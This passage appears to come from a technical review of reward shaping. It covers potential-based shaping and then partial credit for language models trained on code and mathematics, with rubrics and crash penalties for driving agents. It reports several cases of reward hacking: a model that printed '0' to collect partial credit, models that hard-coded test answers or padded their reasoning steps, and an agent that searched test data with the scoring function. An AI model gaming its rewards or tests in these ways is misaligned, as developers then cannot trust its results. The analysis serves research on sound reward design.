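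*Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that potential-based shaping also preserves the best policies among those that choose actions at random with set probabilities, rather than always choosing the same action in the same state. It also shows that an agent using soft Q-learning, which learns such policies, can still learn an optimal one.

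### When no other reward is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, and is not potential-based, then there is some environment and some task reward for which the policies that are best for the combined reward are not best for the task.

This result is about what can be guaranteed when a designer knows nothing about how the environment works and wants an added reward that is safe in any environment. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state the assumption that one may choose the environment's transitions freely. Other kinds of shaping may still work on a particular task. Popov and colleagues' arm learned to stack with rewards that were not potential-based, since it kept receiving them for as long as it held the brick.

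For a single, known task, the designer has more freedom. For example, deducting points for an action that no best policy would ever take is harmless, even though the deduction is not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that leave the best policies of a given task unchanged. But a designer who can tell which actions the best policies avoid already knows a good deal about the solution. Potential-based shaping is safe without such knowledge, although the designer still needs it to make the shaping useful.

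### How attempts end

The proof requires the leftover term γ^T φ(s_T) to vanish, and a designer can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose the potential is 10 minus the straight-line distance to the goal, so it is 0 at the start and 10 at the goal. The safe, winding path to the goal takes 100 steps. A cliff lies nine steps from the start and one unit short of the goal, and falling off it ends the attempt. The arrival bonus is 10, and γ is again 0.99.

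If the designer leaves these potentials in place when an attempt ends, the agent keeps whatever potential it has reached:

- Falling off the cliff is worth 0.99⁹ × 9 = 8.2.
- Reaching the goal is worth 3.7 for the leftover potential and another 3.7 for the bonus, or 7.4 in total.

The best policy is now to jump. If the designer sets the potential to zero in every final state, the leftover terms disappear, so jumping is worth nothing and reaching the goal is worth 3.7. The agent then loses its accumulated potential on the last step, even when it succeeds, and this loss makes the sums equal.

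A time limit raises the same issue. Suppose Popov and colleagues had turned their reward for a lifted brick into a potential of 0.25, with the same faulty measurement of height. At γ = 0.99, an agent that flipped the brick would receive 0.2475 at once and −0.0025 at each later step. These rewards would have a discounted sum of zero if the attempt never ended. If it stopped after 150 steps without resetting the potential, an agent that flipped the brick at the start would gain a discounted total of about 0.055, which is small compared with the reward for stacking.

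Tasks without discounting (γ = 1) need further conditions, which Klassen states. There must be a final state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no more reward, every policy must be certain to reach it eventually, and that state's potential should be zero. These conditions exclude an agent that circles forever, whose undiscounted return might have no finite value to compare.

### Choosing the potential

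The theorem guarantees that a potential won't change the best policy, but not that it will help the agent find it. If the potential is the same in every state, shaping gives the agent no information about where to go. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the example above, with only the arrival bonus, this value is 10 at one step from the goal and 9.14 at ten steps. With these values as the potential, every step towards the goal gives a reward of exactly 0 and a step back from the starting point gives about −0.18, so an agent could find its way by looking only one step ahead.

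A designer who had this function would hardly need to train an agent. In practice, designers have to estimate it, and Ng and colleagues give methods based on distances and on subgoals. They tested a distance-based potential on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent makes about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight squares from the goal gets a potential of −10. They also tried a cruder guess, a potential half as large.

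On another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 times an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly, where n is the number of subgoals already achieved. If that estimate is 20 steps, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. The agent is rewarded only once for collecting each flag, because the state records which flags it already has.

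A bad potential can still waste a lot of training. If it rates a dead end highly, the agent gets a reward for entering it and may explore there for a long time before learning that it does not lead to the goal. Potential-based shaping also might not have taught the arm that clung to its brick to stack it, mainly because preserving the best policy does not ensure that a learner reaches it. Stacking the bricks was already the best policy in that task.

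### Shaping as a first guess

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains more exactly what a potential contributes. Many algorithms store an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they add the reward r to the discounted estimate for the next state and action, subtract Q(s, a) to get the error, and correct Q(s, a) by a fraction of that error.

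Consider two such learners with the same experience. One receives potential-based rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. Its error after a step is

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The other receives only the task's own reward, but starts with the estimate φ(s) for every action in state s. Its estimates are those of the first learner plus the potential, so its error is

r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + φ(s)].

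The two expressions contain the same terms, so the learners make the same corrections and their estimates always differ by exactly φ(s). Since that difference is the same for all actions in a state, it does not affect which action has the highest estimate. Wiewiora proves that the two learners behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

Potential-based shaping thus amounts to giving the learner an initial estimate of how promising each state is, which experience corrects if it is wrong. This helps explain why the method is safe and why it can't replace exploration when the designer has no idea where the solution lies. The equivalence applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. With a large neural network, setting the initial estimates by hand is much harder, so adding the shaping rewards may remain more practical.

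### Rewards that depend on the past

The potentials so far depend only on the current state, but many exploration rewards depend on what has already happened, because they are given for novelty and the same event is novel only once. Motif's reward for a message is its score divided by N^β, where N counts how often the message has appeared in the current game and β is a setting. If a message has a score of 1, seeing it 100 times with β = 1 earns about 5.2 in total, instead of the 100 it would earn without the division. With β = 2, no number of repetitions earns more than about 1.64.

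Dividing by the count stops agents from gaining by repeating short loops, and Klissarov and colleagues introduced it partly to keep agents from fixating on one thing. But it does not preserve the best policy. An agent can still gain reward by leaving its task to collect unrelated new messages, and none of that reward is later subtracted.

The potential can be any quantity that the designer can compute from the history so far, such as the number of different rooms visited, and not just a function of the current state. The terms in the proof still cancel, provided that each step subtracts exactly the value that the previous step added. The quantity must also have the same value at the start of every attempt and be zero at the end. A designer can therefore reward exploration without changing which policies are best, but the agent then loses its exploration bonus before the attempt is over.

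Attempts to avoid these requirements can fail. For example, dynamic potential-based advice was meant to turn any human advice into a potential that the agent learns during training. Later researchers found a flaw in the method, both in theory and in experiments, and proposed a different one to preserve the best policy.

### Potential-based shaping in practice

Robotics researchers have mostly gone on using ordinary shaping rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares these with potential-based rewards on a humanoid robot, a much more complex system than the grids used in most earlier tests of potentials. The potential-based rewards sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to how large the designer made each reward term. The theory suggests this is because scaling up a potential changes every policy's return by the same amount, whereas scaling up an ordinary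 progress reward makes progress worth more relative to the goal, and can make it worthwhile for the robot to repeat a loop that was previously harmless.

More recent work has found larger benefits when agents were stuck on a specific step. The rewards that Molinghen and Lenaerts added for crossing lasers made the puzzle learnable and, because they were potential-based, did not change which policies were best. But the researchers knew which step the agents were missing, and a designer facing a new task may not.

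Potentials also help researchers compare rewards. The 2026 study of rewards written by Claude Opus 5 excluded potential-based differences so that two rewards would not count as different just because one gave more guidance.

Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the hallucinated Oracle. It preserves the best policies for whatever reward the task already has, and the NetHack task's check rewarded the agent for an Oracle that was not there. If hallucinating is the easiest way to pass the check, shaping may only help the agent find that strategy sooner.

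## Partial credit in the training of large models

A language model that writes programs or solves mathematics problems usually earns a reward only for a finished, correct answer. Developers can make this reward denser by giving partial credit, for example for a program that passes some of its tests or for a sound step of reasoning. This is like rewarding a robot arm for lifting a brick, and it can fail in the same way. Results vary widely. In one experiment, a model earned partial credit by writing programs unrelated to the problem. In another, a model began to solve puzzles that it had failed to learn when it was rewarded only for full solutions.

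### A program that prints zero

*Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to write programs in languages with little training data, such as Lua, Fortran and OCaml. The model reads a competition problem and writes a program, which a checker runs on example inputs. The standard reward was 1 if every output was right and 0 otherwise. In a side experiment with Lua and a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers also gave a reward of 0.2 for a program that finished without an error but produced a wrong output.

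The average reward from the 0.2 partial credit clearly rose faster than the reward from full solutions. The model often labeled its answer a "draft", then wrote a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

A short calculation shows when this pays. Suppose an honest attempt passes all the tests with probability s and crashes with probability e. Otherwise, it runs and gives a wrong output. Its average reward is

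s + 0.2(1 − s − e) = 0.2 + 0.8s − 0.2e.

A program that only prints "0" practically never crashes, so it earns 0.2 every time. The honest attempt earns less than this whenever 0.8s is smaller than 0.2e, which means whenever s < e/4. If 30% of honest attempts crash, the break-even success rate is 7.5%:

| Success rate of honest attempts | Average reward, honest attempt | Reward for printing "0" |
|---|---|---|
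| 0.5% | 0.144 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 0.156 | 0.2 |
| 7.5% | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| 15% | 0.260 | 0.2 |

The comparison applies to each problem separately, so even a model that solves a fair share of problems overall gets more reward by printing "0" on the hard ones. It may then start printing "0" on problems it could have solved.

Reducing the credit only partly solves the problem. If the credit is c instead of 0.2, the break-even success rate is ce/(1 − c). With c = 0.05 and the same crash rate, the break-even rate falls from 7.5% to about 1.6%. But partial credit is meant for problems where the success rate is close to zero, and on those problems any guaranteed credit gives a higher expected reward than an honest attempt that might crash.

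The habit of printing a fixed string is also hard to unlearn. If all 32 attempts in a group do this and fail, they earn the same 0.2, so the update is zero. Partial credit was supposed to prevent zero updates when every attempt fails. In that case the zero updates return, and the model has also stopped attempting to solve the problem.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained two models with the partial reward. These solved 13.3% and 15.6% of 105 held-out problems, whereas the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward solved 24.8%. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, where the partial-reward models scored 18.6% and 20.2% and the all-or-nothing model scored 23.0%. This result is weak evidence, because two other runs with the all-or-nothing reward and the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The main evidence for gaming is the result on the held-out problems and the programs themselves.

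Giving credit to programs that ran without errors also led models to submit empty programs. The researchers tried one other kind of partial credit, for programs that passed only the public tests, which appear in the problem statement. It did no better, because models tended to write the expected answers into the code.

The Lua experiment is a clear case of an agent exploiting partial credit, but it does not meet all three conditions for the problem discussed here. The all-or-nothing reward was trainable, since the same model learned more from it than from partial credit. The project also provides evidence that a model can learn despite a very low success rate. In Fortran, the untrained model succeeded in only 0.09% of its attempts at the training problems, about one in 1,100, although its prompt included some advice on the language. Training on the all-or-nothing reward raised its benchmark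 score from about 0% to 15%.

### Paying for the share of tests passed

Printing "0" becomes less attractive if credit depends on the share of tests a program passes. A program that passes seven of ten tests earns 0.7, and a fixed string earns credit only for the tests it happens to pass. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this pass-rate reward with the all-or-nothing reward while holding the other training settings constant.

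The experiments used three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and 3,521 training problems from two collections of programming exercises. Each model made 16 attempts at a problem, and training lasted for 768 updates. All three models were trained with a version of GRPO that divides each advantage by the spread of the 16 scores. One model was also trained with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each attempt with the average of the other 15 and does not divide by the spread.

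The table gives the results on 403 new problems. The first figure in each cell is the percentage solved in a single attempt, and the second is the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model and algorithm | All-or-nothing reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 57.6 | 40.9 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 58.8 | 40.8 / 57.1 |
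| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 30.5 | 22.8 / 28.8 |

With single attempts, the two rewards gave nearly the same results, except that the all-or-nothing reward was better for Qwen3-4B. With 16 attempts, the all-or-nothing reward was ahead by about two points in every row. The gap is small, but its consistency suggests it is real. In the first row's setting, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on the all-or-nothing reward and 8 only by the other. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

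Partial credit sped up early training with GRPO, but training with the all-or-nothing reward caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO divides advantages by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. Suppose 15 attempts pass four of ten tests and one passes five. The best attempt is ahead by only 0.1, but because the spread is also small, its advantage after division is about 3.9. If 15 attempts instead earn nothing and one solves the whole problem, the successful attempt's advantage is also about 3.9. GRPO therefore pushes the model as hard towards one extra test as towards a complete solution, while RLOO gives the two attempts advantages of 0.1 and 1.

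The researchers tested whether changing the reward partway through training could keep the early speed and avoid the later drawback. They trained the first model with the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the all-or-nothing reward for the remaining 512. It scored 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost the same as with the all-or-nothing reward alone. Other studies, on different tasks, report better results from such a warm-up. Giving harder tests more weight did not help here either, with final scores of 40.4% and 55.3%.

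### Why more signal did not help

Programs often passed some of their tests but not all, so the pass rate was in fact denser, and a lack of density cannot be the explanation. Among groups whose attempts did not all score the same, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and almost half of the attempts in them scored strictly between 0 and 1.

The trouble lay in the direction of the updates. Li and colleagues took 392 problems for which a group contained no full solution, the situation in which partial credit should help most. For each problem, they did the following:

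1. They obtained a correct program from a stronger model and kept it out of the training.
2. They measured how likely the model in training was to write that program.
3. They made one small update using the group's pass-rate rewards.
4. They measured the likelihood again.

The likelihood of the correct program hardly changed on average. When the researchers added a rewritten version of that program to the group, the same kind of update clearly raised the likelihood. They then looked at single attempts and found that updates from some in a group made the correct program more likely while updates from others made it less likely, so much of the effect cancelled out.

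One of their examples shows how this can happen. The task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. This involves enormous integers, so the program was too slow for large grids, but it passed 84% of the tests. Another program was closer to the approach that works but contained a mistake, and it passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward was therefore higher for the program that was further from a real solution.

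To see how common this was, the researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to compare every failed attempt with the correct program. They counted an attempt as fixable if it needed only small repairs, and as misguided if it used a different core algorithm, relied on rules of thumb that happened to pass tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had attempts of both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best misguided attempt passed more tests than the best fixable one. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), the reward pushed the model being trained towards at least one misguided attempt and away from at least one fixable attempt.

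The first figure is more reliable. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other instructions and a second judging model, the share of reversals stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share of problems with conflicting updates varied from 21.5% to 57.5%, and the original figure was at the top of that range. The judging model was originally shown how many tests each attempt had passed, which may have influenced its labels. When the researchers hid this information, the share with conflicting updates fell to 41.9%.

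These results show that the pass rate is a poor proxy for progress, but that need not mean the models were gaming it. Some of the misguided attempts, such as programs written to suit the tests, do count as gaming. But the models trained on the two rewards ended up solving largely the same problems. If those trained on the pass rate had learned to pursue it at the expense of correct programs, their success rates should have fallen well behind, as they did in the Lua experiment. In a direct comparison of reward hacking, giving credit in proportion to the tests passed made no significant difference.

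### Giving tests different weights

A pass rate counts all tests equally, although many check much the same thing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found that easy tests often make up most of the score. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of a model's attempts passed it. In TACO, a collection of competition problems, over 90% of the tests were easy for 53% of the problems before training began.

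Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard test. Program A handles the easy cases and fails the hard one, so its pass rate is 0.9. Program B uses the right method but has a bug that makes it fail three easy tests, so its pass rate is 0.7. Rewarding the pass rate pushes the model towards A, even though only B passes the hard test.

The remedy is to give each test a weight that falls with the number of other tests of similar difficulty. In the example, we can divide each easy test's weight by nine. Program A then earns 9 × 1/9 = 1, and program B earns 6 × 1/9 + 1 = 1.67, so B comes out ahead. The researchers' formula does this more smoothly. If a share ρ of attempts passes a test, the weight of that test is

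e^(−αρ) / N(ρ),

where N(ρ) is an estimate of how many tests have pass rates close to ρ. The numerator gives additional weight to tests that few attempts pass, and α sets how much.

Wang and colleagues tested this reward on a model with 8 billion parameters that could make up to four attempts at a problem and saw the test results after each one. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the model solved the following percentages:

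| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, standard GRPO | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty only | 35.2% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty and density | 37.6% |
| Modified all-or-nothing reward, without test credit | 34.7% |
| Modified all-or-nothing reward plus weighted tests | 40.4% |

The raw pass rate did worse than the all-or-nothing reward, in line with the findings of Li and colleagues, but the weighted versions did better. Partial credit explains only part of the 8.8-point gain between the first and last rows. The modified all-or-nothing reward, which gives less reward to solutions that take more attempts, scored 34.7% without any test credit. The weighted tests then added 5.8 points. The gain was much smaller when the model had only one attempt per problem, averaging 1.3 points across six benchmarks.

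This partly conflicts with Li and colleagues' study, in which weighting tests by difficulty did not help. The two studies used different models, problems and weights, and Li and colleagues only roughly imitated an earlier scheme whose details were not public. They sorted the tests into three levels of difficulty once, before training. Wang and colleagues recalculated the weights from each group of attempts, so a test lost weight as the model learned to pass it.

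Another option is to square the pass rate, which makes mediocre programs less attractive. A program that passes half of its tests then earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, and improving from 90% to 100% adds 0.19 instead of 0.1. But squaring never changes which of two programs scores higher, so it cannot correct the cases in which a misguided attempt scores higher than a fixable one. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained two 4-billion-parameter models with what they call a squared-incentive reward. These models outperformed single attempts by models eight times their size, but they were also trained to revise their own programs and could do so several times before answering, so the overall gain does not show how much the reward contributed.

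Fu and colleagues also describe a limit of any credit for public tests. These tests are few and easy, so programs often pass all of them but fail the hidden ones. Their system therefore prompts the model to recheck its program even after it passes, and to look for shortcuts such as hard-coded public test cases.

### Puzzles that needed partial credit

The best evidence in favour of partial credit comes from a different kind of model. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video generator to solve puzzles by producing a short film of the solution. The model starts from a picture of the puzzle, and a program checks whether the 81 frames obey the rules. There were three puzzles:

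- In Maze, the model draws a path from start to goal without crossing a wall.
- In FlowFree, it connects pairs of coloured dots with paths that do not overlap and that fill the grid.
- In Sokoban, it moves a figure that pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck.

The model first learned by imitating videos of correct solutions. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, using either an all-or-nothing reward or one decomposed into parts. For FlowFree, the decomposed reward was a weighted sum of four measurements: whether the dots stayed in place (0.35), whether each colour formed one connected region (0.30), how much of the grid the paths filled (0.20), and whether the paths ran from dot to dot (0.15).

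| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | All-or-nothing reward | Decomposed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Sokoban | 2.9% | not reported | 6.1% |

These are shares of fully solved puzzles, so the improvement on FlowFree means the model solved more puzzles, not just that it earned more partial credit. Partial credit was unnecessary on Maze, where the model often succeeded from the start. Zhu and colleagues state that the all-or-nothing reward also gave little useful signal on Sokoban, but they give no figures for this. The last column comes from their main training run and the second-to-last column from a separate test, so the two may differ in more than the reward.

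They attribute the failure on FlowFree to the rarity of success, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The model produced a group of 16 films for each puzzle. If every puzzle had the same 2.4% chance of success, about a third of the groups would contain at least one solution. The model in the Fortran experiment learned even though, if its tasks also had equal chances of success, only about 3% of its groups would have contained a solution, despite being twice as large.

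The difference may lie in how much a model can learn from a single success. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues found that many of the untrained model's failures in rare languages were basic errors. In OCaml, for example, training reduced the share of programs with syntax errors from 55% to 35%. A model that learns to avoid such errors on one problem does better on all the others. Solving one FlowFree grid may help much less with the next, because each grid needs its own arrangement of paths. This explanation is an inference from two very different experiments, and nobody has tested it directly.

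The decomposed reward had loopholes. The researchers normally penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. When they removed this penalty, the model could produce visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the checking program. In the main run, partial credit worked together with this penalty and a starting model that already drew recognisable solutions.

### Progress markers inserted by a second model

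Some tasks have stages that a program can detect. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. The model writes a program that has to load data, train a predictor and save its predictions. The natural reward is the accuracy of the predictions, but with that reward a program that fails only when saving them earns the same as one that cannot load the data.

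The researchers wanted to pay for the stages that a program completes, such as loading the data or building the predictor. They did so in four steps:

1. The agent writes its program.
2. A second copy of the original model, which does not learn, inserts print statements that report progress, such as "loaded data".
3. The computer runs the program, and a simple text search looks for these reports in the output.
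4. A program that fails earns −10 plus 0.1 for each report found. A program that produces valid predictions earns its competition score, which is usually between −1 and 1.

The second model is there to prevent gaming. If the agent had inserted the reports itself, it could have earned the credit by printing "loaded data" without loading anything. The second model is a frozen copy that earns no reward, so training cannot teach it to insert false reports.

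This separation does not fully close the loophole. The search examines the program's output, so it would still find a match if the agent's own code happened to print the expected words, unless something removed them first. The size of the rewards provides further protection. A failed program that triggers all five reports earns −9.5, while even a poor valid submission earns about −1. A worthless program can therefore gain at most about a twentieth of the distance between complete failure and a typical valid score, compared with a fifth of the full reward in the Lua experiment. An agent would still earn more on average by faking all five reports if it produced valid submissions less than about 5% of the time and its honest failures received no partial credit.

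Yang and colleagues report that the markers made the average score rise and level off faster on the three tasks they show. These scores exclude the partial credit, so the improvement did not come just from collecting markers. Runs that never produced a valid submission were also more common without the markers. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the untrained model could produce at least one valid submission in 128 attempts, so success was rare but possible from the start.

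The researchers also describe an exploit that arose under the sparse reward. One task was to pick out the phrase in a tweet that conveys its sentiment, scored by overlap with the correct phrase. The agent wrote the scoring function into its program and used it to search the test tweets for a promising phrase, instead of training a predictor. The researchers believe the lack of intermediate feedback contributed to this, because loading the training data correctly was difficult and the agent found a way to score without doing so. If they are right, sparse rewards can also encourage gaming when a shortcut is easier to find than the intended route. This is a single example, however, and the researchers do not report whether the markers eliminated the shortcut.

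### Scores for steps of reasoning

A mathematical argument has no tests that it can partly pass, so researchers have trained process reward models, language models that score each step of a solution. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, which makes step scores easy to exploit.

Suppose each step is scored from 0 to 1, a correct solution has five steps that score 0.9 each, and the right answer adds 1, for a total of 5.5. Twenty harmless restatements that score 0.95 each would add another 19. The model would then gain far more from the padding than from the right answer, and it could get most of the total without solving the problem.

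Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported this behaviour in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. When they combined step scores with a reward for the right answer, the resulting models could be worse than those trained on the right answer alone. The models earned high scores by repeating steps that were correct but unnecessary. This early result came from models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but repeating steps can raise the total score in a model of any size.

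One of their remedies is to reward the model for the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. When these rewards are added up, the middle scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and only the difference between the first and last scores remains. A restatement that leaves the score unchanged adds no reward, however often the model repeats it. Another remedy, clipping, limits the reward for a good step so that a long series of good steps can't build up a large total.

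A different approach is to use the lowest score instead of the sum. Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Stop Summation*, under the name PURE. The reasoning is that one wrong step ruins an argument, no matter how good the others are. Take a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and a shorter one with scores of 0.8 and 0.8:

| Way of combining the scores | Longer solution with a bad step | Shorter solution |
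|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Adding up the scores for each step can favour a flawed solution padded with extra steps over a sound one. Using the lowest score instead favours the sound solution, because padding cannot raise a minimum. In the experiments with PURE, training collapsed almost at once when the scores were summed. Taking the minimum gave results comparable to those from rewarding correct final answers, with about 30% as many training steps. The best model combined the minimum with rewards for checked answers on a tenth of the problems.

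Using the minimum step score also has a weakness. An additional step can lower the score but never raise it, so a model can avoid a low score by writing very few steps. Checking the answer counteracts this, since a solution that leaves out the work will often reach the wrong answer.

These methods limit how much a model can gain from errors in the step scores, but none of them corrects the errors. A false step still earns a high score if the process reward model misclassifies it as correct. Agrawal and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained on step scores, which rose without an increase in the share of correct answers.

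DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer of language models, gave three reasons for not relying on process reward models in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to determine whether a step is correct, since automatic labels are unreliable and people can't label enough steps by hand. Finally, a learned reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the language model takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek-R1 instead learned mathematics and programming from rewards based on fixed rules, an approach that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues say it popularized.

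Learned scorers can cause similar trouble in programming. Wang and colleagues compared their weighted tests with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores whole programs. With one attempt per problem, the model trained on the learned scores did slightly worse on average than one trained on the all-or-nothing reward. With several attempts, training on the learned scores collapsed.

### Rubrics and other checklists

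For tasks without a single right answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a report, developers can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are each worth a number of points. A language model usually decides which criteria an answer meets. A rubric makes the reward dense because almost every answer meets some of the criteria.

Adding up rubric points can rank a worse answer above a better one, just as counting tests can. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has ten criteria worth one point each. Nine are about coverage, such as mentioning side effects or advising the patient to see a doctor, and the most important one is that the dose is correct. A long answer that covers everything but gives the wrong dose earns nine points. A short answer that gives the right dose and meets four of the other criteria earns five. A model can therefore raise its score by mentioning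 more topics without getting better at giving the correct dose. This is even easier if the judging model awards points for a mere claim that a topic has been covered.

The FlowFree reward is a similar checklist, but a program checks it. A video in which nothing happens earns 0.35 because all the dots stay in place. The Sokoban reward gives half its points for the final position of the boxes and half for legal moves, so a figure that walks around without breaking a rule can earn 0.5 without pushing any box onto its square.

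A designer can prevent this by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. Zhu and colleagues did so for Maze, where the reward is a score for connecting the start to the goal times a score for respecting the walls. A film that draws a straight line through the walls might score 1 for connection and 0.2 for walls. The average is 0.6, but the product is 0.2. In the medical rubric, multiplying the total by 1 for a correct dose and 0 for a wrong one would reduce the long answer's score to zero.

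However, multiplication brings back some of the sparsity that the checklist was meant to remove. If a model almost never gives the right dose, nearly all of its answers earn zero, and it can no longer learn from the other nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the scores only for Maze, which their model could already solve two times out of three. They used weighted sums for FlowFree and Sokoban, where it rarely succeeded.

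## Smaller penalties and more lenient checks

Besides rewarding partial progress, a developer can make a task easier to learn by penalizing failures less or by accepting results that a stricter check would reject. A smaller penalty can get a hesitant agent to attempt the task, but unless someone raises the penalty again, the agent still loses little reward for failing after it has become skilled.

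### How a heavy penalty stops learning

Suppose a simulated car earns 1 for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing and gets 0 for staying parked. Early in training, it arrives safely on one trip in five. Driving then earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.8 on average, so a sound algorithm will learn to stay parked. But a parked car gets no practice, so it never becomes skilled enough for driving to earn more than staying parked. With a crash penalty of 0.1, driving earns 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12 on average, so the car keeps driving and can improve.

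*IMAGINE* (2026) describes agents that explore simulated buildings. To teach them to avoid collisions, the researchers ended an attempt at the first collision and added a penalty of 3, but the agents learned to stand still.

Ending an attempt when the agent fails can also make failure more likely. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the attempt, and the arm trained without the paper's added safety term came to collide 100% of the time. One possible reason is that the arm loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, so crashing stops the losses. The researchers wanted to compare the safety of agents that had learned the task, so they let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one.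 This change would lead to specification gaming if the arm learned to reach the goal by taking shortcuts through the pillars.

Penalties can sometimes speed up learning. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a penalty for fingertip collisions helped a robot hand improve faster. Without it, the hand spent much of its training pushing its fingertips into the piano, which the simulator's soft-body physics allowed. With or without the penalty, the hand reached the same score after about two million episodes. The penalty was probably harmless because the hand could avoid it by playing differently, whereas an unskilled driver who is penalized for crashing can avoid the penalty only by not driving.

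### Rewards for autonomous driving

The best-known evidence on lenient penalties comes from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, in which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on autonomous driving from 2017 to 2020. They judged that 13 used shaped rewards, for example for overtaking other cars or staying near the centre of the lane. They examined ten publications in detail, and for nine of these they could estimate the returns for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked.

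Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A penalty can look substantial and still be too small. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for driving through a simulated roundabout deducted 10 points for a collision, but it also added points for speed every tenth of a second. At 5 metres per second, the car earned 5 points each time, so 0.2 seconds of driving made up for a collision. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drive that crashed halfway earned 601.5 points and a parked car earned −50. The penalty would have had to exceed about 660 points for the parked car to score higher.

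### Indifference points

The other two rewards ranked the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving became worse than staying parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. At the indifference point, driving and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return of each kind of trip. Solving for p gives

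p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)].

With returns of 1 for success, 0 for parking and −10 for a crash, p is 10/11, or ten safe trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, driving is worthwhile under this reward as long as the car crashes no more than once every 10 × 10 + 5 = 105 km.

Other penalties give the following values for the same trip:

| Penalty for a crash | Success rate at which driving starts to pay | Distance per collision at that rate |
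|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 6 km |
| 1 | 50% | 15 km |
| 10 | 90.9% | 105 km |
| 200 | 99.5% | 2,005 km |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | about 1 million km |

The table shows why designers are tempted to be lenient. The middle column is the skill an agent needs before it has any reason to drive, and the last column is the safety standard the reward sets. With a fixed penalty, a designer can't raise the standard without also raising the skill an agent needs to start driving.

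The seven rewards that favoured the crash have no indifference point, because driving earns more reward than not driving even if every trip ends in a collision. The stricter of the other two, from the 2019 system LeTS-Drive, has an indifference point of about 1 km per collision. A policy at that point would crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- to 17-year-old US drivers do.

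The comparison is rough because the estimate for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying the crash rate of all drivers of that age by 37, and because LeTS-Drive's task was a route of about 40 metres through a single intersection or curve. A kilometre of such stretches is more dangerous than an ordinary kilometre. But at the indifference point, the car would crash on about one crossing in 26, which is unacceptable.

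### From a cheap crash to an agent that crashes

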